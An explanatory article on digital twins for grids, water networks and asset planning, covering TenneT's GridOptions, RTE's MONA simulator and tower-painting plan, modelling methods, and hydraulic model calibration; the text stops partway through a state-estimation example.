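# Digital twins and simulation-based decision support in energy, water and industry: how they work and how far they can be relied on

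## What a digital twin is and how it supports decisions

A digital twin is a simulation model of one particular system, such as a power grid, a waterworks or a factory. It takes in data from that system and helps people predict what the system will do and decide how to respond. A simulation model is a program that calculates how a system would behave under given conditions and actions. Grid companies, water utilities and plant owners use such programs to plan new equipment, prepare the next day's operation and deal with faults. The concept dates from 2002 and the name from about 2010, and engineers still disagree about which programs should be called digital twins.

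### An evening decision at a Dutch grid company

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, checks on the evening before each business day whether the grid can safely carry the expected power flows. One part of its 110-kilovolt network has little spare capacity. Land there is cheap, and developers have asked to connect many solar parks. The operators, who make decisions in the control room or the planning office, face unfamiliar flow patterns.

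When the forecast shows an overload, the operator can pay power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch. A cheaper remedy is to change the connections inside substations. The lines that enter a substation meet on heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically in two and redistributes power over the surrounding lines. Nine substations with several settings each, over a whole day, give far more combinations than anyone could try by hand. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the software that TenneT developed to search these combinations.

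The search relies on the load flow, a calculation of how power distributes itself over the lines of a grid. Its inputs are the grid's connections, the power each generator feeds in and the power each customer draws. Operators cannot choose which lines the power takes, because physical laws determine how it divides, so they need this calculation to learn what a switching action would do. GridOptions first runs a simplified version, the DC load flow, which is fast enough to cover every arrangement in scope. It then runs the full AC version on the 20 to 30 plans that remain after a selection, in the simulator TenneT already uses for daily operation.

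A grid must also cope with failures. The N-1 rule requires it to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Suppose that two identical lines run side by side and each carries 60% of what it can safely bear. Neither is overloaded, yet the pair violates the rule, because the failure of one line would leave the other with 120%. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, a later study with TenneT, express the rule as one number. For an arrangement of connections $g$ in hour $t$, they calculate the load $u_b(g,t)$ on each line or transformer $b$ after the worst single outage, as a percentage of its thermal limit, and take the highest value:

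$$LF_1(g,t) = \max_b u_b(g,t)$$

A result below 100% means that the DC calculation shows no overload in any of the outages examined. Groeneveld and colleagues point out that such a result does not prove that voltages will hold, the grid will remain stable or protection equipment will work as intended.

A dashboard shows the operator the results for each plan and each hour: the heaviest line loading with all equipment working, the heaviest loading after a single outage (N-1), the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads that exceed warning thresholds. In a one-day example from Viebahn and colleagues, the plan that operators normally prefer, with every coupler closed, exceeds the N-1 limits for many hours. An alternative that switches two substations in the morning clears the overloads in all but one time step.

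The software leaves the choice between plans to the operator, who may know things that were not available when the calculation ran. Switching also wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error, so the plan with the lowest loading may not be the best. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected some of this unwritten knowledge by showing operators proposed arrangements and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints for the search.

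Viebahn and colleagues found that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. They left a detailed analysis over many congested days to a separate article. TenneT first deployed a more limited version than the one designed, because new plans every day took too long to compute and gave operators too much unfamiliar material. Instead, the software recalculated the loadings for a fixed shortlist of plans each day, and the team revised the list less often, for instance monthly.

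### Decision support and augmented intelligence

GridOptions is a decision-support system, which is software that gives a person options, predictions or recommendations but leaves the choice to them. Few such systems existed before it in the control room, where operators monitor the grid's measurements and alarms and remotely switch much of its equipment. According to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, engineers facing a congested line mostly rely on their own expertise and on simulations they set up by hand. Software warned them of coming problems but seldom suggested what to do about them.

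Augmented intelligence means designing software to inform human decisions instead of replacing them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues pursue this aim, and they describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. They say it helps by presenting evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional tool presents one recommendation to accept or reject. This design does not guarantee that the human decides, because an operator who routinely approves the top option without reading the rest leaves the decision to the software.

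A digital twin is the model of a system together with its data links. It can feed a dashboard for a person or send settings straight to a machine, but it need not do either.

### Where the idea came from

Michael Grieves, a specialist in product lifecycle management (PLM, the handling of all information about a product from design to disposal), presented the concept in 2002. His slide, titled "Conceptual Ideal for PLM" and reproduced in *Digital Twin* (Grieves and Vickers, 2017), showed a real space, a virtual space, a link carrying data from the real to the virtual, and another carrying information back. Grieves had long dated the idea to a University of Michigan meeting in December 2002, but in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems* (Grieves, 2019) he moved the date to October after finding the same model in one of his earlier presentations. He first called the concept the Mirrored Spaces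 Model and later the Information Mirroring Model. John Vickers of NASA coined the term "digital twin".

The name came into print in NASA's technology roadmaps, released in 2010 and officially dated 2012. They defined a digital twin as a highly realistic, probabilistic simulation of a vehicle that combines physical models, sensor updates and fleet history to mirror the life of "its flying twin". Aerospace engineers wanted this because two aircraft of the same type age differently, so a model of the type cannot show when a particular airframe needs repair.

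NASA's *Digital Twins and Living Models at NASA* instead traces the idea to a "living model" of the Apollo mission in the 1960s, and counts the simulators that engineers used after the Apollo 13 explosion as the first digital twin. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because NASA's concerns the practice rather than the named concept. The practice also has precedents outside spaceflight. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) mentions weather forecasting, which has long corrected numerical models with observations, and model predictive control, which steers equipment by repeatedly forecasting its behaviour.

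### The National Academies' definition

A National Academies committee wrote its definition of a digital twin for use across science and engineering, adapting the wording that the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published in 2020. The earlier definition referred to an "individual/unique physical asset". The committee widened "asset" to any natural, engineered or social system, and made prediction and two-way interaction explicit. The resulting definition has five elements.

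A digital twin represents a specific physical system. A program that can calculate flows in any grid is a simulation tool. It becomes part of a twin when it represents the actual lines and substations of a particular network, such as the 110-kilovolt network of one Dutch region. In the Academies' scheme, the sensors belong to the physical side.

Data from the physical counterpart update the model dynamically. If a line is out for repair or a pump has lost efficiency, the model has to reflect that. The Academies accept slow updating, such as revising the model of an aircraft engine after each flight.

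The model has predictive capability, which the committee explains as the ability to predict beyond the available data. For example, an operator needs to know what would happen if a line failed tomorrow at noon, an event for which there are no measurements.

A digital twin's output informs decisions "that realize value", so its quality depends on its purpose. Grieves and Vickers had described an ideal twin that contains everything an inspection of the product could reveal, down to the atomic level. The Academies ask instead that a twin be fit for its purpose. Willcox, who chaired the Academies' committee, and Segundo add in *The role of computational science in digital twins* that an exact replica is not always necessary or even desirable. A twin can also stop being fit for its purpose when the system or the task changes, so the Academies call for continual validation.

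Finally, data from the system change the model, and the model's results lead to changes in the system, either automatically or when a person acts on them.

### Model, shadow and twin

A second way to distinguish digital twins from other digital representations is by their data links alone. Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the scheme with a car. The design drawing on an engineer's computer is a digital model, because no data pass automatically between it and any vehicle. The dashboard display of speed and mileage is a digital shadow, because data flow automatically from the car to the display but not back. A digital twin requires automatic flow in both directions, so that a change in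 the digital object also changes the car.

The two definitions often agree, but they part company at the edges.

The same model can qualify as a digital twin for one decision but not for another. Suppose engineers update a planning model of a regional grid once a year. If they load the new data by hand, it is a digital model under the data-link test. The Academies' definition sets no minimum update frequency. Grieves offers a usable standard, which is that updates need not happen in real time but must be frequent enough that each use has current information about the system. A yearly update can meet that standard for deciding where to build a line in ten years' time. It does not meet it for deciding which coupler to open tomorrow, because the model may still include a line that a crew took out of service last week.

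A three-dimensional dashboard with live sensor readings looks much more like the popular image of a twin. It shows a pump station in colour, with every pressure up to date, but it cannot calculate what would happen if a pump stopped. Operators can therefore use it to notice trouble but not to compare remedies. It is a digital shadow by the data-link test, and it lacks the predictive capability that the Academies' definition requires.

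A model with live data and good predictions is harder to classify when it can affect the system only through a human operator. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, would call it a shadow because it lacks automatic control. The Academies count it as a twin, as does *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), which allows the output to return as recommendations as well as control. Even specialists use the terms loosely. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses the word "twin" for what it acknowledges is a shadow, because cybersecurity makes direct control of the system very unlikely.

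The Academies' wider reading is more practical for grids, waterworks and plants, where operators often deliberately keep a person between the software and the equipment for security and safety. A strict reading would not count a carefully built tool as a twin because of a restriction its owners chose. But the strict reading separates out software that can move equipment by itself, a distinction that matters for safety. The word "twin" alone does not show which kind a tool is, so anyone assessing one has to ask separately whether it runs in advisory mode, where a person carries out the action, or in closed-loop mode, where the software sends its settings directly to the equipment.

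### Years, the next day, minutes

The cost of a wrong answer, and the chance of catching it, depend heavily on how soon the decision takes effect.

Planners must look years ahead when they decide on new lines and substations. Such projects take several years to build and often finish late, according to *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026). The decisions also depend on long-term forecasts. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that TenneT expects Dutch electricity demand to grow by more than half from its 2022 level of 113 terawatt-hours. If the forecast is wrong, a region may lack capacity for years, or customers may pay for lines that nobody needs. Planners have months to vary the assumptions, try a second model and invite outside criticism, but they cannot wait for the outcome and correct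 the model before they build.

When operators plan for the next day, an error typically costs money. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) puts Germany's spending on congestion management at €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024. An operator who trusts a false alarm may buy unnecessary redispatch, and one who misses a real overload leaves colleagues less time to deal with it. TenneT's operators can wait about an hour for advice, which leaves time for the full AC calculation and for a person to review the alternatives. The grid company can also compare the forecast with measurements the following day, so it can find errors quickly.

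Within minutes of a fault, a wrong switching action can overload more lines and, in the worst case, contribute to a blackout. The operator has time for a few calculations at most. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* describes a full search of substation arrangements as impractical in real time and proposes preparing a small set of good ones in advance. The arrangements can then be checked when there is more time, but they may not suit the fault that occurs.

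Faster computation is shifting these boundaries. Groeneveld and colleagues calculated the complete set of best trade-offs for a heavily congested Dutch day in under three minutes, not counting the load flows they had prepared in advance. A method like this could bring tools for the evening closer to live operation, but it would not give the operator any more time to question the result. Air traffic management also involves decisions at different time scales, from years ahead to the flight itself. Leyli-abadi and colleagues observe that planning up to seven days ahead leaves people ample time to review automated recommendations.

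### Publicity and evidence

Experts repeatedly told the National Academies that the publicity around digital twins "currently outweighs the evidence base of success". This judgement came from expert sessions rather than a count of successes and failures. The committee added that misinformation and disagreement between fields make it hard to separate what exists from what people hope for.

The available counts cover only whether data flows both ways between a physical system and its virtual counterpart. Kritzinger and Karner found in 2018 that publications on full twins were scarce and those on models and shadows were more common. *An Expert Survey on Models and Digital Twins* (2025) cites that work to support the point that many systems called digital twins had no automated two-way exchange. *Digital twins in tourism* (2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that data flowed in only one direction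 in half of them. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 10% of studies demonstrated a feedback loop from the virtual to the physical side.

These figures show that the term "digital twin" is often applied to systems that lack the engineering it implies. They are weaker evidence about usefulness, because a tool without an automatic loop can still help its users and because companies do not publish everything they operate. The more optimistic case also has weaknesses. Zech and David write that twins have reached a steady level of maturity, and they cite reductions of 10 to 20% in maintenance costs and 20% in unplanned downtime. Those numbers come from General Electric, which sells industrial digital technology, and they apply to "digital technologies" in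 general.

Research on the risks is also patchy. In *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) examined existing reviews across thirteen fields of application and found that they treat trust unevenly. The dangers they list include operators misreading a twin's output, or relying on it so much that they no longer understand what the system is doing. Chen and colleagues note that developers usually evaluate the parts of a twin in isolation, and that they judge a surrogate model (a fast approximation of a slow simulation) by how well it predicts, but seldom by whether it leads to better decisions.

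## Simulating a whole system to plan years ahead

A grid company that plans for 2050 has to decide how often to inspect, paint, repair and replace equipment that will still be in use by then. The simplest method is to estimate the lifetime cost of each piece of equipment and add up the results. This works for a million light bulbs that fail independently and that anyone can replace immediately, but not for a complex system, meaning one whose behaviour depends on how its parts affect one another.

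A power grid is complex in this sense for several reasons. Its parts interact. When one line fails, its power moves to neighbouring lines and heats them. The parts also share resources, because the same crews look after many lines and the grid company can switch off only a few lines at a time for work. Effects feed back on their causes, as when breakdowns take up time that crews would have spent preventing other breakdowns. The grid also has thresholds, so extra load on a line does little harm until the total load reaches the level at which protection equipment disconnects the line.

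### A fleet of 100 assets

Suppose a water utility owns 100 identical pumps. Each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the crews can repair three pumps a year. About two fail each year, so no lasting backlog forms. In roughly one year in seven, four or more fail by chance, but the crews soon catch up. If the failure rate rises to 4%, about four pumps fail each year, and the backlog grows by about one pump a year.

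Let $B_t$ be the number of pumps waiting for repair at the start of year $t$, and $p_t$ the failure rate among the pumps that still work. On average, the backlog a year later is:

$$B_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; B_t + p_t\,(100 - B_t) - 3\bigr)$$

With $p_t$ fixed at 4%, the backlog grows more slowly each year because a pump that is already out of service cannot fail again. It reaches about 8 pumps after ten years and 14 after twenty. It eventually levels off at 25, when 4% of the 75 working pumps is three failures a year.

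An accountant who costs each pump separately multiplies its failure rate by the price of a repair. If the rate doubles, the expected bill also doubles, from two repairs a year to four. But the crews can carry out only three, so actual spending on repairs rises by half. Failed pumps also stand idle, which the accountant leaves out by assuming that each one is repaired immediately.

Feedback makes the error larger. Suppose that crews postpone preventive maintenance whenever repairs are waiting, and that each pump in the backlog raises the failure rate of the others by 0.1 percentage points:

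$$p_t = p_0 + 0.001\,B_t$$

With a starting rate $p_0$ of 4%, the backlog now reaches about 13 after ten years and 31 after twenty, and levels off near 74. An engineer examining a single pump would see its failure rate climbing but would not find the cause there.

The same feedback creates a threshold even at the original rate of 2%. If a storm disables ten pumps, the failure rate rises to 3% and 2.7 of the remaining 90 fail each year. The crews can repair three a year, so they slowly catch up. If the storm disables twenty, the rate rises to 4%, 3.2 of the remaining 80 fail each year, and the crews fall further behind every year. The threshold is between 15 and 16 disabled pumps. Hiring a temporary crew to bring the backlog below it would therefore save far more than the cost of the few extra repairs, a saving that would not show up if each pump were costed separately.

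### Four kinds of model

The two equations form a small system dynamics model, which describes a system as stocks, such as the backlog, and flows that fill or drain them, such as failures and repairs. This kind of model makes feedback easy to see and runs almost instantly, but it treats everything in a stock as alike, so a steel tower on the Atlantic coast would count the same as one in a dry valley. Kulkarni, Barat and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Twin as an Aid for Decision-Making in the Face of Uncertainty*, class system dynamics as a top-down method and criticise such methods for missing the individual characteristics of the parts.

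In an agent-based model, each agent has its own state and rules, and the behaviour of the whole system emerges as the agents respond to one another. An agent can be a company, a maintenance crew or, in a looser sense, a single tower. In *Digital Twins for Decision Support*, Kravets, Kurchyna and colleagues propose agents for the steel industry's move from coal to hydrogen, in which a steelmaker and a local energy provider have to coordinate their investments. Their proposal is a conceptual framework, without results from a working model. Modellers have to supply a rule for every type of agent, often with little evidence. Kulkarni and colleagues deal with part of this uncertainty by letting an event trigger different actions with stated probabilities.

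Engineers often use discrete-event simulation for questions about queues. The program keeps a list of coming events, such as a failure, the arrival of a crew or the delivery of a spare part, and jumps from one event to the next. In the pump example, it would replace the average of three repairs a year with individual jobs that start and finish on particular dates. Planners could then see that a crew's idle time in spring can't be used to repair a cluster of failures in winter.

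The effect of a failure also depends on where it happens. Losing two lines in different regions may not affect customers, but losing the only two lines into a town blacks it out. Accounting for location requires a network model, which represents a system as points and the connections between them. The load flow calculation that TenneT's operators use is one example.

Long-term planning tools usually need more than one type of model. Kravets and colleagues recommend a separate model for each layer of a problem, because a single model of everything can become unwieldy. One model might describe the whole economy with differential equations while another follows individual firms.

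For a grid, one simulated year could run as follows. A corrosion model ages each tower according to its surroundings and the state of its paint. The program then draws random numbers to determine which assets fail. A discrete-event model assigns the available crews to repairs and planned work, and a network model calculates how much electricity fails to reach customers. Finally, the program adds up the costs and carries each asset's new condition and any unfinished work into the next year.

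### From one run to a distribution

A single run shows only one possible future, because different random numbers would have caused different assets to fail. Monte Carlo simulation repeats the run hundreds or thousands of times with new random numbers, which gives a distribution of outcomes for each policy. Planners can write the policies themselves or use a search program to generate them.

The average of such a distribution can mislead. Suppose that, in the example of 100 pumps with a 2% failure rate and feedback, a storm disables 30 pumps in the first year of one run out of ten. Ten years later, the backlog is close to zero in nearly all the runs without a storm and around 35 in most of the runs with one. The average over all runs is about four, which is not typical of either group. Planners therefore also look at how often a policy breaks a limit, or at the cost of its worst 5% of runs.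 They may reasonably prefer a policy that costs slightly more on average if it avoids the runs in which the backlog never clears.

To compare two policies fairly, the program should run both against the same simulated storms, so that neither looks better just because it faced milder ones. More runs reduce sampling error. If an event has a true probability of 1%, an estimate from 1,000 runs will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points, and cutting that error to a third takes roughly ten times as many runs. But more runs won't correct errors in the model itself, such as wrong failure rates.

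The French grid company RTE (Réseau de Transport d'Électricité) uses such distributions to schedule work. In its research plan for 2021–2024, RTE (2021) gives the example of taking one piece of equipment out of service. For each week of the year, it calculates how much electricity customers would risk losing, over many possible situations on the grid. Planners can then schedule jobs in the weeks that minimise the total risk, with the crews they have.

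### RTE and the painting of steel towers

RTE's grid has 250,000 towers and 98,000 kilometres of overhead line, according to RTE's *Dossier du maître d’ouvrage*. Most of the grid was built in large waves, first after the Second World War and then during the French nuclear programme. The energy regulator, the Commission de régulation de l'énergie (CRE), consulted on RTE's long-term investment plan in *Consultation publique N°2020-005 du 5 mars 2020* (2020). It reported that the grid was then about 50 years old on average and that an overhead line has a theoretical maximum life of 85 years. From 2030, a growing number of lines will reach that age. If RTE replaced every line at 85, it would have to repeat the post-war building boom on the same timetable.

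RTE wanted to base replacement on the actual damage to each asset, how likely it was to fail and the consequences if it did. In its research report for 2013–2016, RTE called simulating complex systems the most suitable way to compare such strategies. It developed a simulator named MONA with the software company Cosmo Tech and expected the first operational results in 2017.

Most of the published detail about MONA comes from Cosmo Tech, which sells the technology behind it. A Cosmo Tech customer brochure says that RTE has used its simulations since 2015, and that the model covers one million asset components and 30 million planned operations per scenario, over periods of 30 to 100 years. Cosmo Tech calls the product a "simulation digital twin". It informs decisions about one particular grid but does not control any equipment.

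Cosmo Tech, the vendor, also republished a magazine interview with two RTE managers, *RTE Reinvents its Industrial Asset Management*. In it, Serge Blumental, who headed the asset management research, explains that RTE had historically treated towers, conductors and substations as independent, although their maintenance draws on the same limited staff, money and technical resources. The simulator therefore includes the skills and availability of the crews. It also puts a price on harm that does not appear in RTE's accounts, such as undelivered electricity, the danger from a fallen cable, and pollution. These prices help determine which policy comes out best. For example, a higher price on undelivered electricity strengthens the case for early replacement.

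Painting is a good test of this approach because its costs come years before its benefits. A lattice tower is a frame of steel bars, and paint protects the steel from corrosion. A company that paints less saves money this year, but if it waits too long, the bars rust and it has to replace some of them or the whole tower. To compare the options, RTE had to model how the steel corrodes and how much paint slows the corrosion, then link the towers' physical condition to their costs. Gabriel Bareux, RTE's research director, says in the interview that doubling or even tripling the painting effort proved much cheaper in the long run. For certain classes of tower, outright replacement was the better option in the simulations.

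Cosmo Tech also forecasts that, across the whole grid, RTE's ageing assets would have led to an "investment wall" rising from €0.5 billion to €2 billion within 30 years if RTE had kept its existing policies. Like the savings from painting, this result was simulated rather than observed.

### How the regulator used the comparison

RTE built the results into its September 2019 investment plan. Under its "corrosion plan", annual spending on painting would rise from nearly €20 million to about €40 million by 2025 and about €60 million in 2030–2035. RTE estimated that without this increase, the towers would deteriorate faster and heavy maintenance would cost €700 million more over 30 years. These figures appear in CRE's *Délibération de la Commission de régulation de l’énergie du 23 juillet 2020* (2020), the regulator's formal decision on the plan.

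CRE examined the method behind RTE's strategy, including MONA, and supported looking for the best solution over an asset's whole life. It asked RTE to extend this approach to all its renewal policies, for equipment such as transformers and conductors. CRE and most respondents to its consultation also backed the corrosion plan. However, CRE said it was reviewing RTE's methods and not approving a budget, since it decides on RTE's investments each year in a separate procedure. Its support shows that a regulator found the reasoning sound enough to guide policy, but not that the forecast is accurate.

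Cosmo Tech makes a stronger claim. It credits the simulations with a 15% increase in RTE's total operating budget for maintenance and a doubling of the painting budget for 2021–2024, with a further rise from 2025. The painting figures are consistent with the path in CRE's decision, but the 15% is the vendor's own figure.

Promotional accounts also differ from the plan on when the savings arrive. An RTInsights article promoting this kind of software as "augmented intelligence" reported that RTE expected to cut the cost of asset management significantly in the short term. The corrosion plan instead adds about €28 million a year to operating costs and €110 million a year to investment, in return for savings later.

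The size of those savings is hard to check from the regulator's account. In its consultation document, CRE cites RTE's estimate of a net benefit of €400–500 million over 30 years. If painting costs rise steadily between the published figures and then stay at €60 million a year, the additional painting between 2020 and 2050 would cost about €1 billion, more than the €700 million of heavy maintenance it is meant to prevent. The totals can still be consistent if the €700 million is already a net figure, if RTE counted other savings, or if it expects to paint less after 2035. CRE's description of the plan does not make clear which of these applies, and it gives no discount rate, the percentage by which planners reduce the value of future savings.

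RTE also has a financial interest in the model's recommendations. In its tariff decision of December 2020, CRE kept the general rule that RTE bears any overspending on most operating costs and keeps any underspending. Investments, however, enter an asset base on which RTE earns a return. Under these rules, a company could gain by forecasting a large painting bill and then painting less, or by replacing towers that only needed paint. CRE had already announced that it would monitor whether RTE carried out the corrosion plan and would propose suitable rules in the tariff.

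RTE has extended the simulator gradually. Cosmo Tech lists it as in daily use, but RTE (2025), in its research strategy for 2025–2028, more cautiously describes targeted use and a step-by-step transfer to users. The strategy also includes Scoop, a prototype for scheduling the year's planned outages, which RTE is still preparing for its regional planning teams. It will take decades to find out whether the extra paint saves as much as the simulations predicted.

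### Putting the assumptions on the table

Even without a confirmed forecast, a simulation of the whole system has two advantages over the methods it replaces. It can reveal effects that arise from interactions between the parts, such as the storm threshold in the pump example, and planners have to state their assumptions to build it. A rule that every line must be replaced at age 85 also depends on assumptions about corrosion, repair crews and the cost of a failure, but critics can dispute only one number. In a simulation, they can change the corrosion rate or the price of a power cut separately and see whether the preferred policy changes.

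RTE's managers describe a similar benefit inside the company, where specialists had worked with spreadsheet-type tools. Building the model raised questions that the company may not have asked before. Some experts feared that the tool would take over their expertise. The data contained errors, partly because staff had entered much of it by hand, and RTE had to find and correct them while accepting that some would remain.

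People outside the company can use this openness only if they can see the model. In the 2020 consultation, several respondents asked RTE to publish its methods for deciding how large the grid should be and to release the results as open data. RTE shares ReLife, an open-source library of reliability and asset management calculations, so anyone can inspect that part of the mathematics. Repeating the painting comparison would also require RTE's data on its towers and its prices for each kind of harm.

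### One history, several models

The main objection to such models is that very different versions can fit the same historical data. Statisticians say the parameters are not identifiable, and hydrologists call this equifinality. The problem is most serious when planners want to try something new.

Suppose that a grid company has always painted 5% of its towers each year, and that 4% have needed major repairs each year. Its analysts assume a simple relationship, where $x$ is the percentage of towers painted in a year and $r$ the percentage that need repair:

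$$r = a - b\,x$$

One analyst sets $a = 6$ and $b = 0.4$, so paint has a strong effect. Another sets $a = 4.5$ and $b = 0.1$, so paint has little effect and most of the damage comes from other causes, such as faults in the original steel. Both calculate a repair rate of exactly 4% for every year on record. But if the company doubles its painting to 10%, the first model predicts a repair rate of 2% and the second 3.5%. With 100 towers and crews that can repair three a year, the backlog disappears in the first case and keeps growing in the second. Another twenty years of records at the old painting rate would not show which analyst is right.

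The standard checks do not solve this problem. Kulkarni and colleagues ask experts to confirm that a model includes the right elements, then run it on known past events to see whether it reproduces what happened. Both painting models would pass, and no past event can test a painting rate the company has never used.

RTE is likely to face this problem. To estimate the damage to a conductor, engineers need to know the wind, the electrical load and the corrosiveness of the air over several decades, and RTE acknowledges that this history is hard to reconstruct. It also says that the laboratory tests and samples needed to validate predictions are scarce and expensive. Where records are missing, modellers have to fill the gaps with assumptions, and several sets of assumptions may fit equally well.

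Modellers can partly deal with this uncertainty by keeping every set of parameters that fits the past and running each policy with all of them. If more painting gives the best result in nearly every case, planners do not need to know which set is correct. If the best policy changes from set to set, planners can see what to measure next. According to Cosmo Tech, RTE tested uncertain assumptions in this way to find which factors mattered most, and the simulations supported a €3 million programme to examine the condition of its towers. Direct measurements of corrosion can rule out parameter sets that the repair records cannot. RTE has worked on corrosion with the French nuclear research agency and collected samples of equipment from its grid. Modellers can also point out that an age limit or an expert's judgement depends on the same unknown facts without making them explicit.

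This reply assumes that the right explanation is among those the modellers try. If every version leaves out a cause of damage, such as a change in the quality of the paint, they may all point to the wrong policy. The reply also supports the ranking of policies better than the size of the savings. In the example above, both models predict fewer repairs with more paint, but they differ by a factor of four on how many. For the same reason, RTE's conclusion that it should paint more deserves more confidence than its estimate of €400–500 million.

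RTE's painting budget rises in stages, so the company could learn before it spends the full amount, but it would have to paint similar towers at different intervals and record how they age. If it moves all the towers in a region to the same new schedule at once, the next decade of data may again fit both explanations.

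## Keeping a digital twin in step with the real system

An operator choosing between two pumps this afternoon needs a model that matches the network as it is now, while a model that compares painting policies up to 2050 can run on last year's data. No utility can measure everything in its network, so the model has to estimate the rest from a limited number of sensors. Drinking-water networks are a good example because the physics is fairly simple and most of the equipment is buried.

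### What a hydraulic model contains

A water twin needs three kinds of data, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers article *UNC Charlotte learns about its water system through a digital twin* (2026). Asset data describe each piece of equipment. For a pipe, they include its position, elevation, diameter, material and installation date. Network data record what each end of the pipe connects to and which way water can flow. Resource data describe how the system performs, such as its flows and pressures.

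Modellers usually do the calculation with EPANET, a program developed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), a study of water losses in Jordan, calls it the standard for modelling distribution networks. EPANET represents a network as junctions joined by pipes, pumps and valves, with tanks and reservoirs supplying the water. The modeller assigns customers' water use, called demand, to the junctions.

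The program then solves two sets of equations. The first expresses conservation of mass. At every junction $j$, the water flowing in minus the water flowing out equals the demand:

$$\sum Q_{\text{in}} - \sum Q_{\text{out}} = D_j$$

The second expresses conservation of energy. Engineers measure pressure as pressure head, the height in metres to which the water would rise in an open vertical tube. Ten metres correspond to about one bar. Adding the elevation of the pipe gives the total head $H$, which falls along the pipe because of friction. A common formula for the loss, named after Hazen and Williams, is:

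$$H_i - H_j = \frac{10.67\,L}{d^{4.87}}\left(\frac{Q}{C}\right)^{1.852}$$

Here $L$ is the pipe's length and $d$ its diameter in metres, $Q$ is the flow in cubic metres per second, and $C$ describes how smooth the inside of the pipe is. A pipe 1 km long and 30 cm wide, with a $C$ of 130, loses about 6.4 m of head when it carries 100 litres per second. If deposits reduce $C$ to 100, it loses about 10.4 m at the same flow.

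Given the tank levels, pump settings and demands, the program searches for the heads and flows that satisfy all the equations at once. It then calculates how much each tank fills or empties before the next time step and repeats the process. For example, a tank with a surface area of 500 square metres that gains 50 litres per second rises by 36 cm in an hour.

### What the sensors leave out

A utility typically measures the flow out of its pumping stations, the levels in its tanks and the pressure at selected points. It seldom knows how much water each street is using, how rough the pipes have become, where they leak or whether a crew has left a hand-operated valve half closed. The modeller fills these gaps with estimates, such as a typical daily demand pattern scaled to customers' bills. According to *Data-driven strategic sensor placement for detecting disinfection by-products in water distribution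 networks* (2025), engineers have adjusted the demand patterns and pipe roughness values in a calibrated EPANET model to match field data.

To make up for missing sensors, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins*, combined a demand forecast with an estimate of its uncertainty at each junction and concentrated sensing where the uncertainty was greatest. With 40% of the junctions covered, the error in estimated demand was 33–34% lower than with uniform sampling. They tested this on three standard benchmark networks, not in the field, and a utility with a few dozen sensors for thousands of junctions has far lower coverage.

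Sewers present the same problem. *Generalized hydraulic neural operators turbocharging sewer digital twins* (2026) infers the water depth at unmonitored manholes and uses the depths to calculate flows throughout the network. With sensors at no more than 30% of the manholes, the coefficient of determination $R^2$ was 0.965, where 1 is a perfect match. According to the study, this is adequate for uses that need only moderate accuracy, but not for a high-fidelity twin. The study also found that an error in one inferred depth spreads to the adjacent pipes.

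*Digital Twin Applications in the Water Sector* (2025), a review of 147 studies, explains that simulators such as EPANET need a connection to live data, a method for keeping the model's state current, a description of the equipment's controls and limits, and a scheduler that delivers results on time. The connection alone takes a lot of manual work. Utilities collect readings and send remote commands through a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), which stores each signal under a short label. The label often gives little information about the sensor's location, so engineers have to match labels to the model one by one. They also need to record each signal's units, clock and known faults, such as a fouled sensor, because even a correct reading becomes a wrong input if its timestamp is wrong.

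### Slow and fast corrections

Engineers correct a twin through calibration and state estimation. Calibration adjusts parameters that change slowly, such as pipe roughness, until the model's output matches measurements. State estimation calculates the system's most likely current condition, such as its heads and flows, from incomplete and noisy readings. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers can calibrate a model offline, but updates that support live decisions have to finish in time to act on them.

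A digital twin makes errors when it confuses a change in the system's current conditions with a change in its physical properties. On a hot afternoon, for example, people water their gardens and the pressure drops. If the software attributes the drop to rougher pipes, it will match the afternoon's readings but underestimate the pressure the next morning. It should instead raise its estimate of demand and leave the pipe roughness unchanged. The distinction is not absolute, however. *Survey of Mathematical Models of and Numerical Methods for Fluid Dynamics* (2025) lists friction coefficients among the quantities that a water twin may update, alongside depths and velocities.

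As with the two painting models, a twin can match the data well after calibration and still have the wrong parameters, even when the data are live. *OpenTwin* (2026) tested a twin of a mobile phone network whose true settings were known. Calibration reduced the median error in the monitored performance measures from 14.4–34.9% to 2.7–6.5%, but only about four of the eleven adjustable parameters moved towards their true values, and the others moved away.

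### Combining a prediction with a reading

The simplest form of state estimation combines one prediction with one reading. Suppose the model predicts a pressure head of 50 m at a junction, with a variance of 4. Variance is the square of the typical error, so the prediction is typically off by about 2 m. A sensor at the junction reads 46 m with a variance of 1, which means a typical error of 1 m. The weight on the sensor is the model's share of the total variance:

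$$K = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

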